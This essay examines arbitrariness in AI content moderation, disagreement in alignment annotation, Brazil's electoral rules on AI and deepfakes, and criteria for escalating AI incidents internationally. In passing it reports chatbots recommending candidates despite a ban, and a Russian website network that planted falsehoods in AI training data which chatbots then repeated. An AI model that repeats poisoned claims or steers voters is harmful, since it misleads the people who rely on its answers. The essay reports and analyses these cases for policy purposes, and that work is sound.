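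Human review may not remove the arbitrariness, however. If a classifier's random seed determines which posts reach a reviewer, chance still affects the outcome. A reviewer who sees the score may also defer to it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, states that earlier research offers little evidence on whether such arbitrariness carries over into final decisions.

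Moderation also requires reviewers who can read the language. Tonneau and colleagues simulated what Twitter's reported staff could have achieved by working through ranked lists of tweets. English, French and German users would have seen meaningfully less hate speech, but Portuguese would have remained "effectively unmoderated". The tweets date from the middle of Brazil's 2022 election campaign, when a shortage of reviewers was probably a bigger problem for Brazilian users than the choice of seed.

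The 2024 percentages may also apply less well to Brazilian elections, because the experiment used English data and moderation can vary a great deal by language. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), researchers gave Microsoft's chatbot Copilot prompts about the European Union elections. Its safeguards blocked 93% of the prompts in English and 23% in Greek. Blocking a chatbot's answer is a different task from removing a post, but the gap suggests that English results may not hold in other languages.

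The change of subject from toxicity to election claims matters even more. A toxic sentence often contains signs of hostility in its wording, but a false election claim can be polite. For example, a moderator needs the official count to judge a statement that a polling station recorded more votes than it had voters. Predictive multiplicity would very likely occur among Portuguese classifiers of election claims too, since researchers have found it in tasks as different as predicting income and reoffending. Its rate could be higher or lower than 34%. Gomez and colleagues did not measure this, but someone could by retraining a Portuguese classifier many times on claims that Brazilian fact-checkers have already rated.

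### Consistency in newer models

The 2024 classifiers are now old technology. The larger of the two had about 355 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and had to learn the meaning of "toxic" from labelled examples. A platform can now give its written rules to a much larger language model and ask for a decision, instead of training its own classifier. The random seed therefore matters less, but other choices can still change the decision.

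The choice of system affects how speech is moderated. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, generated more than 1.3 million sentences by combining 125 groups with set phrases, and ran them through seven moderation systems. For identical hateful sentences about "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.417 with OpenAI's moderation tool to 0.943 with Mistral's. The scores are not strictly comparable, because some measure a model's confidence and others are its rating of the content. Some differences look like matters of policy. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's tool treated slurs as harmful even in friendly sentences, while other systems seemed to give more weight to the overall sentiment. A platform could defend either approach, but it could not defend a difference caused by a random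 seed in the same way.

The wording of the instructions also matters. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) introduces the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where differently structured prompts produce similar average accuracy but different answers to individual questions. A company that picks one of these prompts makes much the same kind of unexplained choice as one that picks a seed.

Moderation decisions come closest to random when a company saves money by batching, which means asking a model to judge many posts in one prompt. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, gave five small open models the same 2,000 social-media comments in batches of 25, then shuffled the comments into new batches. The shuffle changed 13–16% of the decisions about harm, while trivial changes such as rewording the instruction changed 4–7%. For four larger models, the shuffle changed 8–15%. Overall accuracy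 barely changed in the small models and rose slightly in the larger ones, so a company that checked only accuracy would have missed the changed decisions.

This is worse than the seed problem in one way, because a single deployed model can give the same post different verdicts on different days. Voting is also less effective. When Xie and Alanwar had the small models judge each batch in nine different orders and took the majority, more than half of the changed decisions remained, partly because the same neighbouring posts were still in the prompt. They recommend judging ambiguous posts one at a time. Storing the processed shared instructions for reuse recovers most of the savings from batching.

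The most encouraging results come from models with a full written policy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and gave several recent models up to 177 rules to apply. When the researchers varied how much of the policy a model received, 95–96% of its decisions stayed the same. Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, usually agreed. Easy cases partly explain this stability, since a quarter of the posts came from verified organisations and no model flagged any of those.

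In a random sample of 1,000 posts, only 27 broke the rules. Google's Gemini 3.5 found 67% of these, and Bluesky's own system found 12%. However, 45% of the posts that Gemini flagged were acceptable to the human annotators. Bluesky's system flagged very few posts in this sample, and all of them broke the rules.

Majumdar and colleagues also asked the models which rules supported each decision. When two models agreed, they mostly cited similar rules, but when they disagreed, one might cite the definition of rudeness and the other an exception to it. Such disagreements are more like those between human judges, who can read the same law and weigh its parts differently. The cited rule may not have produced the decision, but it gives a user something to contest.

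### Who decides when principles conflict

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025), which Machado co-authored, is his next paper with the Harvard group and is about this kind of choice. According to the Berkman Klein Center, this paper and the 2024 one both appeared at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The paper examines alignment, the effort to make a model behave as people intend. Developers commonly show annotators two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the annotators' choices, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

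Developers may also write down principles, but principles can conflict. If someone describes a pain, "take an aspirin" may be the more helpful answer, while "see a doctor" better follows a principle of referring people to experts. The annotator has to choose between them, and nobody records why. The paper calls this freedom to choose "alignment discretion".

To measure it, the researchers took 21 principles from an earlier project and two public collections of human choices between pairs of answers, one from the AI company Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. They asked the model GPT-4o which answer in each pair better followed each principle. If at least one principle favoured an answer and none favoured the other, they called it a consensus. They counted an annotator who chose against a consensus as arbitrary, which is not what the word means in the 2024 paper.

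Where principles conflicted, the researchers counted how often an annotator sided with each one. They turned each annotator's counts into a ranking of the principles, much as chess ratings turn game results into a ranking of players. They could then compare two annotators by the share of principle pairs that the two ranked in opposite order. A score of 0% means identical rankings, 100% means reversed rankings, and unrelated rankings would average 50%.

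Principles conflicted in about 15–20% of the answer pairs. When there was a consensus among the principles, human annotators went against it in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. The reward models that the team trained on these choices learned the human priorities fairly well, with ranking differences of 14–21%, but the language models trained with those reward models did not. On Anthropic's data, Mistral-7B differed from the human ranking by 44% and Llama-3 8B by 71%, no better than before the training. The commercial versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by 35% and 37%.

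Buyl and colleagues concluded that annotators and models each build something like a private legal system. The evidence for this is mixed. Llama-3 went against the consensus in 48–67% of cases, but a model that picked answers at random would do so half the time. Llama-3 may have been bad at comparing answers rather than committed to different values. Buyl and colleagues also write that Mistral went against the consensus more than half the time, but their results show this only for PKU-SafeRLHF; on Anthropic's data the figure was 8–9%.

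The human figures depend heavily on GPT-4o. The annotators had never been given the 21 principles, so "arbitrary" means that they disagreed with GPT-4o's reading of them. GPT-4o scored below 1%, as expected, because it was compared with its own answers. The researchers acknowledged this problem. They were also troubled that free speech ranked so low among the principles, but they had used the part of Anthropic's data that focuses on avoiding harm, which is poor evidence of how people value free speech in general.

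The paper still improves on the 2024 argument, in which Gomez and colleagues contrasted random models with judges who follow rules. Machado and his co-authors accept, following legal theorists such as Aharon Barak, that no system of rules works without discretion, and they ask how to control that discretion. They argue that decision-makers should explain how they apply principles, open the process to human review, and correct it in response to feedback.

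Platforms could use the same method on their own rules. A company could record which rules favour removing a post, which favour leaving it up, and how often its moderators or models give priority to each. For election posts, the record would show whether protecting the vote usually takes priority over protecting political criticism. A Brazilian user who sued over a removed post could ask the court to examine the record.

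## Generative AI in Brazilian elections and the response to AI incidents

Generative AI, which makes text, images, audio or video on request, can also produce the posts that platforms have to judge. Machado has published little about its use in elections. He made his clearest remarks on the technology in October 2023 at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum (IGF). He did not mention elections in that session, which IGF's *Generative AI and Synthetic Realities* (2023) transcribes.

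Machado acknowledged the problem of deepfakes, synthetic or altered recordings that make people appear to say or do things they did not, but he expected new ways of establishing trust to deal with them in the medium term. He worried more about chatbots. People can compare the results of a web search, but a chatbot compresses everything into one answer, and its users have few ways to check it or find other views.

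When a student asked about cloned voices, Machado replied that scammers in Brazil already used them very often on WhatsApp. He compared the technology to knives, which people still misuse after thousands of years of laws. He wanted a combination of limits on criminal use, better tracing of where content comes from, digital literacy, and a public that mistrusts audio and checks it by other means. However, voters who learn to distrust recordings may also dismiss genuine ones.

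### The electoral court's rules on AI

Congress had passed no law on AI in campaigns, so the TSE regulated it, as Santano (2025) explains in *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras*. Resolution 23.732 of 2024 added four main rules to the court's general regulations on campaign advertising:

- Anyone who uses AI to create or alter campaign material must say so prominently and name the technology. Small edits, such as improving the sound, are exempt.
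- Nobody may help or harm a candidate with synthetic audio or video that creates or alters the face or voice of a person, whether living, dead or fictitious. The person's consent makes no difference, and a candidate who breaks the rule can lose their registration or seat.
- A campaign may use a labelled chatbot to talk to voters, but the chatbot may not pretend to be the candidate or any other real person.
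- The platforms' duty to remove certain content immediately during a campaign, or share liability for it, extends to AI material without the required label.

Resolution 23.755 of 2026 went further. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish new AI content that shows a candidate or public figure, even with a label. The resolution also bars chatbots from ranking, recommending or suggesting candidates and from giving opinions that favour or disfavour them, according to ITS Rio's *Como as IAs recomendam voto nas eleições de 2026?*

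The chatbot rule comes closest to addressing Machado's 2023 concern, but covers only part of it. A chatbot can refuse to name a candidate and still give a one-sided account of someone's record. The rule also covers indirect influence on a voter's choice, which is broad enough that it might include an accurate comparison of two tax plans. A cautious company could respond by blocking political questions altogether.

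### One video from posting to removal

Suppose that eight days before a run-off, a supporter makes an AI video in which a candidate for governor seems to admit taking bribes. She posts it on a social network without a label, and a friend saves it and forwards it to a WhatsApp group.

The rules work reasonably well on the social network. The video is false, has no label, and uses the candidate's face and voice to harm him, so the platform should remove it without waiting for an order. If it does not, the candidate's lawyers can ask an electoral judge to intervene. The video would have broken the rules even with a label. Automated moderation makes arbitrary errors, so it could still miss altered copies.

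Enforcement is much harder on WhatsApp because the company cannot search encrypted messages, and a forwarded video has no public address for a judge to list in an order. The TSE's advertising rules also exempt messages that individuals send consensually in private or in restricted groups. The sender could still face prosecution for knowingly spreading false claims about a candidate, but someone in the group would first have to report her. It is unclear whether the TSE's exemption or the STF's rule for private messages covers large open groups.

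The definition of a deepfake appears to conflict with the labelling rule. Suppose a candidate's campaign releases a labelled advertisement in which an AI-generated nurse, who does not exist, praises his health policy. The labelling rule seems to allow this, but the deepfake ban covers fictitious people and so seems to forbid it. Coura, Liz and Gomes, in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, trace the inconsistency to a change in technology. Making a deepfake used to require an existing video, but generative AI can now produce the same result without one, so the court's distinction between deepfakes and generative AI treats similar cases differently.

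The deepfake ban covers only audio and video. A fake photograph of the candidate accepting an envelope of cash could do as much damage as the video, but the court would have to rely on its rules about labels and false content. A better definition of a deepfake would depend on whether the material deceives people about what a real person said or did. The photograph would then count as a deepfake, and the campaign could keep its labelled nurse. A Brazilian government working group has recommended that Congress define "deepfake" in Bill 2338 of 2023, the country's general AI bill.

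Under the ban around voting day, nobody has to decide whether a video is true, but a platform still has to work out whether AI made it. In Argentina, a court acted too late to stop a fake video from spreading just before a vote. The video appeared on X the night before the Buenos Aires city election in May 2025 and showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party's leading candidate had withdrawn. The city's electoral court gave X two hours to remove it, but by then many people had seen it and the vote was only hours away. Brazil's 2026 rule would have made such a video unlawful as soon as it was posted, but the platform would still have had to find it.

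### How much AI content researchers found

The 2024 municipal elections were the first under the new rules. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's research group, counted 78 confirmed or alleged uses of AI. IVADO (2025), a Canadian AI research consortium, cites the lab as finding at least 75 cases in the six months before the vote in which local politicians or their supporters used AI to promote themselves or damage opponents.

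More than 450,000 people ran for office that year, so the number is very small. The count is also incomplete, because researchers can't see videos that circulate only in private chats. The alleged cases may inflate it slightly, since a politician can call an embarrassing but genuine recording a fake.

Five of the targets were women candidates whose faces appeared in deepfake pornography. Such videos do harm even if no viewer believes them, and a study of changed votes alone would miss that harm. IVADO warns that the videos often discourage women from seeking office.

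For the 2026 campaign, the fact-checkers at Agência Lupa counted more than 900 viral items edited with AI. That is about twelve times DFRLab's count, but the two aren't directly comparable. DFRLab counted cases in local races, while Lupa counted viral items in a general election, which may include jokes and ordinary advertisements. Together, the counts suggest that AI content had become a routine part of campaigning, but they don't measure how many voters it deceived.

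Researchers also asked chatbots "who should I vote for?", and some chatbots suggested candidates, which shows that companies had not fully complied with the ban. To learn whether the suggestions mattered, researchers would need to know how many voters asked the question and what they did with the answer.

### When an AI incident becomes international

At The Future Society, Machado works on the broader problem of how governments should respond to AI incidents, which are events or patterns of events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. He co-authored *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*, which The Future Society published in August 2026. It proposes a six-pillar, internationally distributed system for managing incidents. According to the Berkman Klein Center's notice, the report argues that damage from general-purpose AI "does not respect borders" and that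 governments lack adequate ways to share information about it. An earlier report by The Future Society (2026), on a meeting in Athens, found that the capacity to respond to serious incidents existed formally but not in practice.

Francesca Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed proposal in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. Machado helped conceive the paper, took part in the research, and edited and supervised it, while his five co-authors wrote the draft. The team narrowed 27 possible considerations, drawn from AI laws and from fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety, to eight criteria. An assessor applies the criteria in order to decide whether to escalate the incident to an international response, send other countries an alert, or take no international action.

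The paper covers harm to "democratic norms", so it can apply to elections, although none of its test cases is Brazilian. Suppose a group outside Brazil uses one commercial video generator to make 300 fake clips of a presidential candidate and posts them from apparently unconnected accounts in the ten days before the run-off. The table applies each criterion to this example.

| Criterion | Question | Deepfake campaign |
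|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a causal factor? | Yes, AI made the clips |
| 2 | Is the system in an excluded field? | No |
| 3 | Does the incident involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, uncontained theft of a dangerous model, or a developer's loss of control? | No |
| 4 | Is it part of a pattern? | Yes, so assess the clips together |
| 5a | Is there harm in a recognised category? | Yes, democratic norms |
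| 5b | Does the harm reach level 4 on a five-level scale? | Unclear |
| 6 | Does stopping the spread require international coordination? | Yes, if foreign companies or authorities must act |
| 7 | Does irreversible harm affect other countries? | Arguably |
| 8 | Did a near miss reveal a serious weakness elsewhere? | Relevant only if the earlier criteria do not lead to escalation |

A "yes" to the third criterion leads to immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm. Election interference is not on that criterion's short list, so the campaign continues to the fourth.

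The proposal improves most on existing law by counting incidents with a common cause as one if they occur close enough together. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model, 60 days for a shared context, such as the same affected population, and 90 days when different models show the same behaviour. A single clip might seem minor, but the 300 clips easily qualify as one incident.

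If the group had used several generators and spread its work over six months, the assessor might have missed the connection. The paper's summary lists a shared adversary among the links to look for, but the detailed criterion leaves it out, and Francesca Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

Severity is harder to assess. Level 4 means serious and potentially lasting harm, but the scale's numerical thresholds suit injuries and financial losses better than manipulation. The paper's closest test case involved sexualised deepfakes that users made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. In one passage the combined harm passes the severity threshold, but in another no category of harm reaches level 4 and the incident escalates only because it crossed borders. The paper calls the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for large-scale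 manipulation and psychological harm, so it would give little guidance to an assessor ten days before an election.

The sixth criterion would probably decide whether the incident escalates. Even if all the confirmed harm is in Brazil, the clips are still spreading and the operators are abroad. The incident escalates if Brazil needs a foreign company to close the operators' account or foreign police to identify them. This criterion would give no clear reason to involve other countries if Brazilian campaigners had made the same clips and Brazilian courts could deal with them. Most of the 2024 cases came from local politicians and their supporters and would probably have stayed with the TSE, which seems right for a case like a fake video of a mayor.

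A domestic campaign could still escalate under the seventh criterion, irreversible harm. The paper expresses this harm as a number, *D*, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (permanent damage). The assessor estimates *D* separately for stopping the harm, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and restoring society. The true value is rarely known early on, so the first decision uses the worst value consistent with the initial reports.

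In the Brazilian example, platforms can remove the clips and nobody has lost control of the generator, so *D* could be low for the first three. But a country can't easily undo a presidential election, so the worst-case value for society would be close to 1. The assessor then asks whether the damage affects other countries through "interconnection, dependency, or precedent". Almost any attack on a national election could set a precedent, so the criterion needs a narrower test.

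Francesca Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten real incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. Because the researchers applied their own criteria, the test was more useful for finding gaps than for showing that other assessors would agree. The framework excludes no field, yet in this test the researchers discarded a case of military targeting because it was military.

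Two of the cases that escalated involved Russian influence operations. In one, a network of more than 280 websites published pro-Kremlin falsehoods so that AI developers would collect them as training data. The research company NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. Machado feared something similar about chatbots in 2023.

### Who would hold the data and make the decision

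No single organisation could see the whole campaign. The company behind the video generator would have the operators' prompts and account details, and social networks would know how far the clips had spread. WhatsApp would have some account data but not the messages. The TSE would have complaints and court orders, and Brazilian fact-checkers would have examples.

Companies have little reason to volunteer what they know, so Francesca Gomez and colleagues see a case for mandatory reporting. They suggest that developers share totals and trends instead of private conversations. Even mandatory reporting may not be enough for influence campaigns. Gomez and colleagues drew their Russian cases from a group of four linked incidents, three of which left no useful trace in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and outside auditors linked the incidents. Public incident databases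 would be a poor substitute in Brazil because they rely heavily on English-language news.

Existing reporting laws would not fill the gap either. California's SB 53 mainly covers incidents involving death, injury or property damage. The European Union's AI Act includes breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, but a company would struggle to judge during a campaign whether such a breach had occurred.

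Developers and governments would also need to know how much viral AI content is normal in a campaign. If hundreds of AI items go viral in every campaign, treating each election as an emergency would make the warnings meaningless. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Francesca Gomez and Machado propose setting baselines for continuing harms and deciding how sharp a rise should trigger escalation. Lupa's count could help establish a baseline for Brazil if the agency repeated it with the same method at each election.

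The paper leaves open which institution would decide. The TSE has the expertise and most of the Brazilian evidence, but it already writes and applies the campaign rules. A government ministry would be a worse choice, because the president it answers to may be a candidate. An independent technical body could assess the evidence and advise the court, and the foreign ministry could be responsible only for contacting other countries.

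A government could misuse the incident label against lawful speech. None of the eight criteria requires the content to be false or unlawful. The researchers also left out intent, because assessors can rarely establish it quickly. Leaving it out makes sense for a stolen model or a chemical weapon, where the danger is the same whatever the motive. But in politics, intent helps to separate disinformation from satire and honest mistakes. A widely shared AI parody of a president could meet the first two criteria, and officials could then claim it harmed democratic norms.

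Escalation only starts an international response and would not itself remove the parody. But a platform that received an official warning about an "AI incident" might delete the video anyway, as it might after an informal notice from the TSE. For election content, the framework should require evidence that the material deceives people about a fact, and should state that an incident label is never a removal order. The deciding body should also publish its reasons promptly, so that the video's creator can challenge them before the vote.
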